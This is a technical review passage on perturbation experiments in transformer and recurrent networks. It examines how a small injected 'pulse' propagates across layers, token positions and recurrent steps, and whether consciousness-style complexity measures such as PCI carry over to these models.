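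Jaca and colleagues found a pattern that looks quite different when they made tiny changes to the input vector of a single token in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and measured the size of the resulting difference after every layer. The difference grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. The same happened in a second model, Phi-4-mini.

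These findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. If v is the injected direction, then

(size of δ)² = (part of δ along v)² + (rest of δ)².

The part along v can fall while the rest rises. The invented numbers below show the value each measure would give for a single response, assuming the difference is perpendicular to the unpulsed state.

| Time since pulse | Part along v | Rest | Size of difference | Length of unpulsed state | Cosine similarity |
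|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after | 6 | 0 | 6.0 | 10 | 0.86 |
| 10 layers | 2 | 8 | 8.2 | 40 | 0.98 |
| 20 layers | 0.5 | 8 | 8.0 | 80 | 0.995 |

The size of this response grows and then levels off, while its projection almost disappears. Cosine similarity makes recovery look nearly complete, but only because the unpulsed state has become so much longer that a difference of 8 hardly changes its direction.

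The projection decays because some layers after the pulse add a component opposite to v. Each layer adds to the stream without erasing it, so if later layers added nothing along v, a pulse of length 6 would keep a projection of 6 all the way to the output. The layers that reduce the projection can create new differences in other directions at the same time.

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) calculated the Jacobian of each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a matrix that describes what the layer does to a very small difference in its input. The first five layers mostly turned a difference into unrelated directions, whereas late layers tended to stretch or shrink it along its existing direction. When they multiplied the matrices for all 32 layers, only about seven of the 4,096 possible directions remained strong at the end. They calculated each Jacobian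 for a token in isolation, so this figure leaves out any effect of attention to other tokens.

Different early pulses should therefore tend to look alike at the output. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors that steered a model at different layers produced similar average differences at the final layer. The cosine similarity was at least 0.75 for every pair that did not involve steering at the last layer. Recording only the final layer will miss much of what distinguishes one pulse from another.

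### How strong the pulse should be

Jaca and colleagues varied the strength of their pulse and found that, in the middle layers, the size of the response was proportional to the strength raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007. Doubling the pulse therefore multiplies the response by 1.99, close to the doubling expected of a linear system. Over this range, then, the shape of the layer profile doesn't depend on the strength of the pulse.

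They also worked out how each part of a layer affects a small difference. The feed-forward networks stretch it on average in all but the first few layers, and attention can stretch it in every layer. Before each of these steps, normalisation rescales the vector to a standard length, which removes the part of the difference that points along the vector and shrinks the rest if the vector is long. The residual connection carries the original difference past all these operations unchanged. A flat section of the profile therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the layers aren't changing the difference.

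When a pulse is very weak, the measured response reflects rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic. Using 16-bit numbers, Jaca and colleagues found that the response stopped shrinking at about 0.0005, which is the gap between neighbouring numbers the format can represent in the range where most activations lie. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) compares pulses of strength 0.1 with pulses of strength 10⁻¹⁰. At the smaller strength, the pulse's direction made little difference because rounding errors, amplified through the layers, dominated the response. An easy way to detect this problem is to run the experiment at two strengths and check that the response scales with them.

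Hahami and colleagues injected much stronger pulses, aimed at meaningful concepts, after several layers had run. Jaca and colleagues' linear result may not hold under those conditions, so the profile of a strong pulse should be measured at that strength.

### Do later layers repair the disturbance?

In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) reports an unusually clean recovery. Guda set aside the direction of the predicted token, then picked out the few directions along which a model's states differ most between prompts. About an eighth of the way through each of ten models, Guda rotated the part of the state in those directions by just over 100 degrees. In the seven dense models, which use all their weights for every token, that part returned to within 2 degrees of its original orientation by the second-to-last layer. Recovery was weaker in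 the models that send each token through only some of their weights. With more varied prompts, the largest of these still had an error of about 30 degrees. The measurement covers only a few directions, so it doesn't show that the rest of the state recovered.

Not all models recover to the same degree. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) gave five models text containing typing errors, scanning errors and similar changes. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, between 21% and 60% of the initial divergence disappeared by the final layer. In Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B, the divergence mostly grew with depth and no more than 5% disappeared, except when the error replaced a word with one that sounds the same. Llama-3 is a close relative of the model that recovered from Hahami and colleagues' injections, so recovery probably depends on the disturbance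 as well as the model. Labiosa and colleagues measured divergence by cosine similarity, which can rise just because the residual stream grows.

One possible mechanism works between neighbouring layers. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, a layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer added. When they doubled the earlier layer's addition, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they removed it, the next layer often pushed in the direction of the missing addition. The effect was absent early in training and appeared later, so it is learned.

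This correction can't produce overall recovery by itself. Patrawala and colleagues found no such correction in the Phi family, yet Phi-3.5 recovered the most in Labiosa and colleagues' tests. Llama 3 and Mistral show the correction clearly but barely recovered. The correction may still make the first step after a pulse unrepresentative, especially if the pulse resembles something that the pulsed layer normally adds.

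The word "repair" also suggests that the network detects damage and switches something on to fix it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They took four models that were judging statements true or false, weakened the main internal signal for the answer in steps, and measured how much each of 81 later components then contributed to the verdict. For 68 of them the contribution followed a straight line,

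contribution = baseline + γ × signal strength,

with a fixed slope γ. In 52 of the 68 the slope was negative, which means that the component *always* pushes against the signal, including when nobody has touched the network. Weaken the signal and the opposition weakens too, so the verdict falls by less than expected and the network appears to have compensated. A component that waited for damage would have produced a flat line followed by a jump. The straight line held only within the normal range of the signal, so stronger pulses might still reveal something else. Within that range, "recovery" is a safer word than "repair".

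### Growth rates per layer

A Lyapunov exponent is the average rate at which a small difference between two runs grows or shrinks per step, taken over a run long enough for the average to settle. Li and colleagues adapted it to layers as a quasi-Lyapunov exponent. For a very small pulse at layer m, followed to layer n, it is

λ(m, n) = ln(size of δ at n / size of δ at m) / (n − m).

The exponent is called "quasi" partly because each layer applies a different function and the number of layers is finite. If a response grows eightfold over four layers, stays level for 20 and halves over the last four, its exponent is 0.52 over the first four layers, 0.09 over the first 24, 0.05 over all 28 and −0.17 over the last four. Because the number of layers is finite, the average has no long-run limit to converge to, so the exponent describes a particular stretch of layers and can't be interpreted without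 knowing where that stretch starts and ends.

Li and colleagues report that shallow layers mostly make differences converge and deep layers make them diverge. Jaca and colleagues saw the opposite, early growth and late contraction, but they used a different measure. Li and colleagues changed one coordinate and scored each coordinate of the next layer's output separately, counting it as divergent only if it changed by more than the pulse. If the total difference doubles but spreads evenly over the model's 5,120 coordinates, each coordinate changes by only about 3% of the pulse, and all of them count as convergent. Their map therefore can't separate growth of the difference from its concentration in a few coordinates, and a researcher who wants to know whether the response grew should use the size of the whole difference.

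Li and colleagues also take the deep-layer divergence as a sign of chaos. But chaos is a property of long-run behaviour, which a sequence of 40 layers, each applying a different rule, does not have. Jaca and colleagues look for chaos along a different time axis, the sequence of generated tokens.

### Can a single sweep count as an evoked response?

When layer depth is treated as time, "the response spreads" means that successive layers transform a difference on its way to the output. In a brain, the response can move from one region to another, and an experimenter can record every region at every moment. In a transformer, the layer number gives both the response's location and its time. Reaching layer 30 therefore doesn't show that a response is strong, because any difference that the intervening layers don't cancel will get there. The response can still vary in size, direction, and the number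 of coordinates and token positions it involves.

There is a reasonable case for calling this an evoked response, because it is a difference that a pulse makes to later activity, in a known causal order. The layers also resemble steps of a continuous process. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) describes a line of work that treats each residual update as a step of Euler's method, which approximates a smooth change by many small additions. The activity also has a regular pattern that depends on the order of the layers. When Fernando and Guitchounts plotted each coordinate's value against its rate of change, the average coordinate looped almost 11 times over the 64 recordings. The loops disappeared when they shuffled the order of the layers.

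The argument against using layer depth as time is that a forward pass on a fixed text has no equivalent of the late part of the brain's response, which comes after activity has had time to return to regions it has already passed through. That late part accounts for most of the difference in PCI. Fernando and Guitchounts, who favour treating depth as a dynamical system, acknowledge that transformers lack the inherent time-evolving dynamics of recurrent networks. Adding layers would not create such a stage, even though 32 layers already make a long sequence of processing, perhaps longer than any the cortex completes before activity starts to return.

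Layer depth is a good time axis for studying how a disturbance reaches a model's output, and the single sweep through the layers is the right thing to record for that purpose. Depth is a poor basis for extending PCI's reasoning to transformers, because that reasoning depends on parts that keep affecting one another. A high complexity score along depth could come from the differences between layers alone. A low score would be just as hard to interpret, since the architecture rules out re-entry regardless of the pulse.

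## Using token positions and generated tokens as time

A pass through the layers gives only a few dozen time steps, but a text can contain thousands of tokens, so token position provides a much longer time axis than depth. A researcher records the same coordinates of the same layers at each token position, and each column of the response matrix corresponds to one position.

Unlike layers, token positions are all processed by the same weights, so the update rule stays constant and each coordinate keeps its role within a layer. For example, coordinate 17 at layer 10 plays the same role at position 400 as at position 12. The protocol determines whether the network receives outside input and whether activity can return.

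In fixed-text replay, the input token at each step comes from a set text, so the pulse can travel between positions only through attention to stored activity. In free generation, the model generates each new token, so the pulse can also change a token and re-enter the model at layer 1. Because of this extra route, results from one protocol do not reliably predict results from the other.

### How to run each protocol

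Fixed-text replay takes four steps.

1. Choose a text, split it into tokens once, and use that list of tokens in both runs. A text that the unpulsed model has written will do.
2. Run the model without the pulse and save the activations at every position.
3. Run it again on the same tokens, adding the pulse after one layer at one position.
4. Subtract the unpulsed activations from the pulsed ones, and check that the difference is exactly zero at every position before the pulse.

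The model still calculates probabilities for the next token, but the researcher doesn't use them to choose it. Both runs can use prefill, so even a time course of 1,000 positions needs only two forward passes, each of which processes its positions in parallel.

Free generation also takes four steps.

1. Give both runs the same prompt and pulse one of them, either in the prompt or at one generated token.
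2. Let each run choose its own tokens, either by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, or by sampling with shared random draws.
3. Save the tokens as well as the activations, up to a limit set in advance.
4. Find the first token that differs between the runs, and analyse the stretches before and after it separately.

Sharing random draws takes some care. A simple way to sample is to lay the candidate tokens end to end along a line from 0 to 1, each as long as its probability, and pick the token where a random number falls. If tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, a random number of 0.69 selects B. If a pulse changes the probabilities to 0.10, 0.52 and 0.38, the same number selects C, even though B has become more likely relative to both A and C.

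*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) uses a method that avoids this problem. It adds a separate random number, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to each token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability), then selects the token with the highest total. If both runs use the same random numbers, another token can replace the original only if its logit has risen relative to the original's, so B stays B in the example. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) records the random numbers from one run and reuses them after a change to the input, as a pulse experiment would.

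The code that adds the pulse also has to account for whether the cache is on. With the cache on, each decode pass processes only one new position, so code that adds a vector to "the last position" will stimulate the model continuously by pulsing every new token. With the cache off, the model recomputes the whole text for each new token, so the code must add the pulse at its original position on every pass. Otherwise, the recomputed activations will no longer include the pulse after one token.

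According to *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), an edit during cached decoding persists only if it can affect a key or value that later steps will use. A pulse after the last layer comes too late to change any key or value, so it has no effect at later positions in replay, though it can still change the next token in free generation.

### A second peak 63 positions later

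Luick (2024), in *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, used fixed-text replay to produce a response that looks strikingly like a late component in a brain recording. Each text was a sequence of 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 tokens again. Luick shrank the input vector of one token by 5% and measured the size of the difference at every later position, then repeated this for each token in turn. The response at lag k is the average over all pulsed positions i:

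C(k) = average of |δ(i + k)| after a pulse at i.

At the last layer of Gemma-2-2B, the response was strong at the pulsed token and then decayed. At a lag of 63 it rose sharply to a second peak, which also decayed gradually.

The second peak comes from induction, a mechanism by which a model continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. If B followed A earlier, the model predicts B when A appears again. Suppose the pulsed token is B, at position i. Token A is at position i − 1 and appears again 64 tokens later, at i + 63. The model predicts the next token there using information from the earlier B, whose vector Luick changed.

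The lag is therefore the length of the repeated sequence minus one, so a sequence of 20 tokens should give a peak at a lag of 19 tokens. This lag depends on the text the researcher wrote, whereas the latency of a late component in the brain depends partly on how fast signals travel and how long cortical networks take to interact.

The peak also did not come from a late stage of processing. The model computed all 128 positions in parallel, so the response 63 positions away went through no more layers than the response one position away.

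For the same pulse, the lag of the second peak also depends on which layer the researcher records. In the early layers of Gemma-2-2B, the second peak was at a lag of 64, where the pulsed token appears again. It moved to 63 between roughly layers 15 and 20 of the model's 26.

The effect is robust across pulse strengths and models. In Gemma-2-2B, the response kept its shape for pulses from 0.5% to 30%, and its size was proportional to pulse strength below about 10%. GPT-2-XL and Llama-3.2-3B showed the same shift towards a lag of 63. However, Luick tested only repeated random tokens, and ordinary text contains many overlapping relationships that could produce peaks at many lags.

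### What the prompt leaves for later tokens

Several 2026 studies examine whether information a model stores while processing a prompt affects what it generates later. In *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, Li (2026) gave models a rule, such as "cancel an order only if its status is pending", and a field containing the order's status. Changing the status from "pending" to "shipped" should change the decision from cancelling to refusing.

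Li then replaced parts of the cache with values computed for the new status. Replacing only the field's own keys and values left the old decision in place. On a scale where 0 is the old decision and 1 is a complete switch, Llama-3.1-8B scored −0.028. Recomputing everything after the field scored 1. In three models, replacing the eight most influential later positions scored 0.74 to 0.79, while replacing eight random ones scored at most 0.035.

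So the models had already computed a conclusion while processing the prompt and stored it at a few later positions, often punctuation marks or line breaks. The response to a pulse can spread in the same way, through an intermediate position to the generated text. Researchers can test for this by blocking attention from the generated text to the pulsed position. Any response that remains must have travelled through other positions.

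Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test in *Beyond the Opening* on three reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They replaced the first word of the working, which is in effect a strong pulse to one input vector. They kept up to 199 of the following tokens fixed and then let the model continue freely. On school mathematics problems, replacing a word such as "Okay" with "To" cut the average remaining length of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's working from 1,461 tokens to 419, while accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 86.3%.

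To see where the response occurred, Liu and colleagues also compared the model's next-token probabilities under the two openings while keeping the rest of the text fixed. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. The 10% of positions with the highest values accounted for 69–82% of the total divergence. These peaks were more common early in the text but also occurred much later, with long stretches of low divergence between them.

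The response may still have been present in the hidden states during the quiet stretches. When the model is almost certain of the next token, a difference in the hidden states may barely change the output probabilities. A protocol that records only outputs could therefore show a series of separate responses even if the internal difference was present throughout.

When Liu and colleagues blocked attention to the first word at the sensitive positions, the gap in length between the two openings shrank by 51–96%. Most of the effect therefore seems to depend on direct attention to the changed word. Li, by contrast, found that the changed field's keys and values accounted for less than 1% of the decision. Reasoning may explain the difference. When Li let an 8-billion-parameter model reason before deciding, replacing the field's keys and values was enough to switch the decision completely, because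 the model attended to the field again while reasoning.

In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) skipped one layer while a model processed its prompt, then restored it for generation. Later layers still behaved differently during generation, and skipping a middle layer tended to have the largest effect. But the generated words could also differ, so the effect could have come from the activity stored from the prompt, the new words or both. Replaying one fixed continuation with and without the skip would isolate the effect of the stored activity. Zhang and colleagues also averaged each layer's contribution over the whole generated sequence, which removes the time course.

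The right direction for a pulse may also depend on which part of the text receives it. In *DecodeShare*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identified a small set of directions that a model's hidden states share across tasks during generation. Removing these directions during generation damaged the model's decisions much more than removing a comparable set estimated from prompts.

This result is consistent with the rule that prefill and decode give the same activations at the same position. Shao and colleagues took their prompt states from the last position of the prompt, so they were comparing different positions in the text. A researcher who wants to pulse generated tokens can therefore run a finished text through prefill and choose a direction from the generated part.

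### When the pulse changes a word

Jaca and colleagues studied free generation in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B using greedy decoding. Their prompts asked for long answers, such as a technical review of propulsion systems for interstellar travel. They added a random vector of length 0.00035 or 0.0004 to the input vectors of the whole prompt, so this pulse had no single token position. They compared the final-layer states of the runs with and without the pulse at each new token, using cosine distance and a sliding window of 16 tokens.

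In about 90% of pairs, the response had two stages. At first, both runs produced the same tokens and differed only in their hidden states, and this difference sometimes shrank. Once one run produced a different token, the distance between the runs jumped, the texts quickly separated, and the distance levelled off. The other 10% or so followed different patterns, so a single pair is a poor guide to how a model responds.

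Jaca and colleagues tried to fit an exponential curve to the growing distance to estimate a Lyapunov exponent. The fits were generally poor because the distance grew in jumps. They therefore added a second measure, the first-divergence time:

T = the number of generated tokens until the two runs first choose different tokens.

They treat a short first-divergence time as a sign of stronger chaos, much as physicists use the time a chaotic system takes to become unpredictable.

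#### Growth or a close call?

Under greedy decoding, a pulse changes the next token only if it raises a competitor's logit, relative to the leader's, by more than the gap between them. A tiny difference is therefore enough when two tokens are almost tied, while even a growing difference has no visible effect when the gap is large.

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, examined these near-ties using rounding error as the disturbance. They ran the same models in two 16-bit number formats and found that between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different texts. With TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, 59 of 100 mathematics problems diverged. The median gap between the top two tokens at the point of divergence was about 0.00001, and 30 of the 59 cases were exact ties. At matching steps in problems that did not diverge, the median gap was about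 5.9. The amount of accumulated error in the hidden states didn't distinguish steps where the token changed from steps where it didn't.

The first-divergence time may therefore measure how long the model takes to reach a close call, and reveal little about how fast the difference grows. Varying the pulse strength could separate these explanations. If the hidden difference stays about the same size and close calls arrive at random, doubling the pulse should roughly double the chance of a change at each token and so halve the average wait, say from 200 tokens to 100. If the difference grows exponentially at a rate λ, doubling the pulse shortens the wait only by the difference's doubling time, ln 2 / λ. At a growth rate of 0.02 per token, the wait would fall from 200 tokens to about 165. The strengths that Jaca and colleagues used span only one doubling, from 0.00025 to 0.0005, so a wider range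 would make a better test.

A very strong pulse can change the first generated token, which leaves no latent stage to measure. Jaca and colleagues say a pulse should exceed the rounding floor, but the strengths they list for their main experiments are slightly below it. If the unpulsed run repeats exactly, the pulse must have triggered the divergence, but rounding could have determined the size and direction of the early difference. Repeating the experiment in 32-bit precision would show how much rounding mattered.

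First-divergence times also depend on the task. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compares different software for running the same models and finds that texts diverge much earlier on difficult benchmarks. Researchers should therefore compare pulse sites on the same prompts. Some pairs will not diverge before the recording ends. Leaving them out would make the average first-divergence time look too short, so researchers should report how many there were.

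#### Limiting how far the pulse can travel

To test whether attention carries the pulse forward, Jaca and colleagues allowed each token to attend only to itself and a limited number of tokens before it. With a window of one token, the runs never diverged. With very small windows, they diverged almost at once. With intermediate windows, they stayed together throughout the recording, and with large windows they diverged after a delay. Jaca and colleagues attribute the intermediate result to the pulsed prompt leaving the window while the generated tokens are still identical.

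By the reachability rule, each layer can carry a difference forward by at most w − 1 positions when the window is w tokens long. This model has 28 layers, so the pulse can reach at most 28(w − 1) positions beyond the prompt. For a window of 11 tokens, that is 280 positions, far beyond the point where the prompt leaves the window. If the texts still match after 280 generated tokens, the difference is exactly zero from then on and the runs can never separate.

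### After the texts diverge

Before the first token that differs, each position contains the same token in both runs, so subtracting one run's state from the other's at the same position isolates the effect of the pulse. After that, position 60 might contain "sail" in one run and "the" in the other, and most of the difference between the states may reflect the different words. Even a small difference in wording can cause this problem. If one run writes "a laser sail" and the other writes "a large laser sail", every later word is one position out of step, even if the rest of the text is identical.

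*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) describes the same difficulty with typing errors. A misspelling can change how the text splits into tokens, so changes at matching positions may not fully explain a fall in similarity between the two versions. Texts may also differ in length. In the TinyLlama experiment by Du and colleagues, 24 of the 59 diverging pairs did, by up to 236 tokens.

One solution is to align the texts before comparing them. Among other measures, Jaca and colleagues used dynamic time warping, which stretches parts of one sequence to match the other as closely as possible. Alignment can show that two texts contain similar passages. But one aligned step may cover one token in the first run and five in the second, so latencies and growth rates no longer have a clear meaning.

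When Jaca and colleagues compared sentences, each converted into a single vector, the curve grew gradually instead of in abrupt jumps. They attribute this to each vector combining information from many tokens, so the smooth curve isn't evidence that the underlying change was gradual.

The size of the difference also becomes less informative once a pulse has changed a word and the texts have separated, because it is then about as large as the difference between any two continuations of the prompt. A pulse barely strong enough to change a word can have the same final effect as one ten times stronger, or as a rounding error. A complexity index computed from this stretch would mainly reflect how varied the two texts were.

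An extra run can separate the direct effect of the pulse from the effect of the new words. Let A be the text from the unpulsed run and B the text from the pulsed run. The researcher replays text B through the model without the pulse, then splits the difference at any position into two parts:

x(pulse, B) − x(no pulse, A) = [x(pulse, B) − x(no pulse, B)] + [x(no pulse, B) − x(no pulse, A)].

The first bracketed term is a fixed-text response, and its positions match because both runs use text B. The second is the effect of the new text without any pulse. If the second term accounts for nearly all the difference, the pulse is acting mainly through the text.

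During free generation, activity returns to the lower layers only if it is large enough to change a generated token. Models that feed back continuous vectors instead of tokens don't have this threshold and are better treated as recurrent.

### Treating 256 tokens as a brain recording

*Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, by Ugail and Howard, applies measures from neuroscience to GPT-2-medium as it generates text. In each trial the model generated 256 tokens. Ugail and Howard recorded 32 coordinates from each of blocks 1, 4, 7 and 10 at every new token, which gave 128 channels and 256 samples. They did not deliver a pulse or compare matched runs, so they measured ongoing activity rather than an evoked response.

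Ugail and Howard ran 15 trials in each of five conditions. In three, the intact model answered complex prompts, answered complex prompts with very random sampling, or followed instructions to repeat a word or phrase. In the other two, the model answered complex prompts after damage to blocks 20 to 23, the last four of its 24 blocks. They either removed 12 of the 16 attention heads in each of these blocks or added random noise to the blocks' weights.

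Their index, Ψ′, is the average of two standardised scores. One is based on the Hurst exponent, which is about 0.5 when a signal has no long-range correlations and higher when its fluctuations persist. This score is highest when the exponent is 0.7, which they chose because it is typical of the waking brain. The other score is metastability, which is how much the synchrony between channels varies over time. They measured it in slow rhythms with periods of about 7 to 20 tokens.

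| Condition | Hurst exponent | Metastability | Ψ′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex prompts | 0.721 | 0.041 | 0.411 |
| Repetition | 0.672 | 0.039 | −0.575 |
| Very random sampling | 0.691 | 0.040 | −0.194 |
| Attention heads removed | 0.722 | 0.039 | 0.167 |
| Noise added to weights | 0.717 | 0.040 | 0.191 |

Ugail and Howard standardised the scores across all 75 trials, so Ψ′ averages zero and only shows how the conditions compare with one another. Complex prompts scored significantly higher than very random sampling but did not differ significantly from the two damaged conditions (p = 0.113 and 0.125).

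The paper reports that the comparison with repetition was not significant after correction for multiple tests, with a t-statistic of 2.48. However, its means and standard errors imply a t-statistic of about 7.9, so the significance tests need checking before anyone relies on them.

Ugail and Howard point out that a transformer's "time" counts tokens and has no direct conversion to the sampling rate of a brain recording. They therefore chose the frequency band for metastability empirically. It does not correspond to a brain rhythm, and they recommend repeating the analysis with other bands.

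The text itself can also create long-range correlations. Cagnetta and Acevedo (*Deep Latents, Long Memory*, 2026) measured how similar a layer's activations are at positions a given distance apart. The similarity faded more slowly with distance in deeper layers, both in a small transformer trained on artificial sequences and in Gemma 2 9B on ordinary text. In the artificial sequences, where they knew the hidden structure, features that persisted over a stretch of text explained 55–95% of the correlation at the fourth of five layers. A high Hurst exponent may therefore reflect a text that stays on one topic. Repetition and very random sampling change the text, so they could change the exponent even if the network works the same way.

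In the two damaged conditions, the text is the only possible cause. Under the reachability rule, damage to blocks 20 to 23 can reach blocks 1, 4, 7 and 10 only by changing a token that the model then receives as input. The damaged blocks store keys and values, but at later positions each block can use only those it stored itself.

If a researcher gave the intact and damaged models the same 256 tokens under the same numerical conditions, all 128 recorded channels would match exactly. The fall in Ψ′ from 0.411 to 0.167 or 0.191 must therefore come from differences between the texts, whether the damage or chance caused them. When Ugail and Howard used only blocks 1 and 4, removing attention heads unexpectedly raised the score from 0.196 to 0.444, and they suggested that such differences, which they called "altered token trajectories", might be the reason. The same explanation applies to every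 result from the damaged models.

It also means that the intact model would produce the same Hurst exponents and metastability if it read the damaged model's text. To measure what the damage does inside the network, a researcher would need to replay a fixed text and record blocks 20 to 23.

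## Using recurrent steps as time

Recurrent networks pass their whole state from one step to the next, so the effect of a pulse can return to the same units without changing a generated token. Any difference in the state at step 10, however small, feeds into those units at step 11.

Recurrent steps are the closest match to the milliseconds of a brain recording because activity feeds back into the network and the update rule f stays constant. The architecture also doesn't limit the length of the recording, since a researcher can keep applying f for as long as the response lasts. The same f applies to a pulse at step 10 and a pulse at step 500, so pulses at different steps are easier to compare than pulses at different layers.

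A recurrent step represents a length of time only if the network models something that takes time. For example, in *Response function as a quantitative measure of consciousness in brain dynamics*, Du and Huang (2025) fitted recurrent networks to recordings from a monkey's cortex, sampled 1,000 times per second, so each step represents one millisecond.

To measure the response, a researcher again subtracts an unpulsed copy of the network from a pulsed one, now after every step. Both copies start from the same state.

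### How long a pulse lasts

The simplest recurrent network is a single unit with a connection to itself:

x(t + 1) = a · x(t) + u(t),

where u is the input and a is the strength of the self-connection. If both copies receive the same input, it cancels when we subtract them, and the difference after t steps is aᵗ times the original pulse.

| Steps after the pulse | Remaining, a = 0.9 | Remaining, a = 0.5 |
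|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% |
| 5 | 59% | 3% |
| 10 | 35% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 12% | 0.0001% |

The response takes 44 steps to fall below 1% with the stronger self-connection and 7 steps with the weaker one. A ten-step recording would therefore capture almost all of the response with the weaker self-connection, but would end while the response with the stronger one was still at about a third of its original size. With a self-connection of exactly 1 the pulse would never fade, and above 1 it would grow.

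Suppose two units, A and B, have no self-connections, and each passes 0.9 of its value to the other at every step. A pulse of 1 to A produces 0.9 in B after one step, 0.81 in A after two, and 0.35 in A after ten. If we cut the connection from B back to A, B still reaches 0.9 after one step, but both units are at zero from the second step on.

In a recurrent network, "the response spreads" can mean that activity reaches units the pulse did not touch (transmission) or that it returns to units it has already passed through (reverberation). A list of the units that responded would include A and B with or without the return connection, but the time course distinguishes the two cases. Cutting the return connection shows how much of a response depends on reverberation.

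### What to feed the network after the pulse

The input cancelled in the example above only because the unit was linear. Most recurrent networks squash their activity with a curve such as tanh, which flattens out as its input grows. Take a unit that follows

x(t + 1) = tanh(0.9 · x(t) + u).

With no input, the unit rests at 0, and 81% of a small pulse remains after two steps. With a constant input of 1, it rests at about 0.95, where the curve is nearly flat, and only 0.7% remains after two steps, even though the connection has the same strength. A protocol is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the input after the pulse, for which there are four main options.

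| Input after the pulse | Is the rule the same at every step? | How the pulse can return | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Through the network's connections | The network may fall into a state it never occupies in use |
| Constant | Yes | Through the network's connections | The response may depend on the value chosen |
| Replayed from a recording | No, but it changes identically in both runs | Through the network's connections | The response may take its rhythm from the input |
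| Live | No, and it can change differently in each run | Also through actions and the environment | The environment may produce much of the response |

With no input or a constant one, the dynamics are autonomous, because a constant input can be treated as part of the update rule. This is the simplest case mathematically, but removing the input can change what a network does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025), trained networks without input settled from random starting states to a single fixed point, a state that f leaves unchanged. When the same networks received random input, they moved in orbits whose size grew in proportion to the variance of the input. Measuring their response to a pulse without that input would therefore tell us little about how they respond in use.

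Input can also suppress chaos in a network. Rajan, Abbott and Sompolinsky (2009), in *Stimulus-Dependent Suppression of Chaos in Recurrent Neural Networks*, simulated 1,000 units with strong random connections. Without input the network was chaotic, so a small difference between two runs would grow exponentially. A weak 4 Hz input added an oscillation on top of the chaos. When they raised the input's amplitude from 0.04 to 0.2, the chaos disappeared and the network's activity became periodic, following the input. In this periodic state, the effect of a small pulse dies away.

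The kind of input matters as well as its strength. Rajan and colleagues needed an amplitude of 0.44 to remove the chaos with a 20 Hz input. In *Interactions between Intrinsic and Stimulus-Evoked Activity in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2009), an identical step input to every unit also suppressed it. But *Suppression of chaos in a partially driven recurrent neural network* (2023) shows that if too few units receive the input, making it stronger will not suppress the chaos. The minimum share of units needed depends only on how chaotic the network is without input.

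Replayed input, the recurrent version of fixed-text replay, is usually the best default. The researcher records every input during the unpulsed run and feeds the same sequence to the pulsed copy, even if the pulsed copy's outputs would have changed it. This keeps the network in its working state and confines the response to the network's own connections.

The match to the brain is still imperfect, because a patient in a quiet room receives little input that changes over time. *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* (2026) separates change driven by input from change that a population of neurons generates itself, and finds that the population's own dynamics dominated in every brain dataset it examined. If input drives most of a network's activity, replay could produce a response that mainly follows the rhythm of the input. Repeating the experiment with constant input would help to detect this.

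### Complexity peaks near the edge of chaos

In *Transition to chaos separates learning regimes and relates to measure of consciousness*, Mastrovito, Liu and colleagues (2024) computed PCI-ST, the index that counts state transitions, for recurrent networks of 198 units. The networks had to recognise handwritten digits, which they received one row of pixels per step. Before training, PCI-ST rose as the random connections became stronger, peaked near the point where the largest Lyapunov exponent turns positive, and then fell sharply.

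Networks that had learned nothing showed this whole pattern, so a high score does not require learned computation. A difference in connection strength alone can also make one network score higher than another.

The sharp fall probably occurs because PCI-ST subtracts the pre-pulse baseline, and a chaotic network makes many transitions without any pulse. Subtracting a matched unpulsed run instead could give the opposite result. In a chaotic network, the two runs diverge until they differ about as much as two unrelated stretches of activity, and a compression index might score that difference highly. The two methods should agree much better in a network that is quiet before the pulse.

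Du and Huang measured the size of the response instead of its complexity. They fitted a separate network to each two-second stretch of recording, gave all 128 units a tiny push and measured their average activity five steps later. The response was slightly weaker under anaesthesia than before it or during recovery. But five steps is only five milliseconds, well before the late stage in which Casali found most of the difference in PCI. Du and Huang present detailed results for only one monkey. Their result shows how excitable the fitted networks are, but not whether a response goes on to reverberate.

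### A PCI-style test in a gridworld

In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) ran a version of PCI on small artificial agents in a gridworld. An episode lasts up to 32 steps. At each step the agent sees a seven-by-seven patch of squares and chooses one of seven actions. It must remember two brief cues while it moves around, then report each one when a signal appears. Phua trained the agents to imitate a program that solves the task.

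The test compared three designs. The feedforward agent has no memory and responds only to its current input. The gated recurrent agent has 64 units and computes at each step how much of its old state to keep. The workspace agent adds four memory slots of 16 numbers each, which feed the part that chooses actions. Its design follows global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes.

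Phua injected a pulse of noise into the workspace, recorded the workspace states that followed, converted them to zeros and ones, and compressed them with a Lempel-Ziv algorithm. A larger compressed file gives a higher score, which Phua calls raw PCI-A. The table gives means and standard deviations over 20 separately trained copies of each agent.

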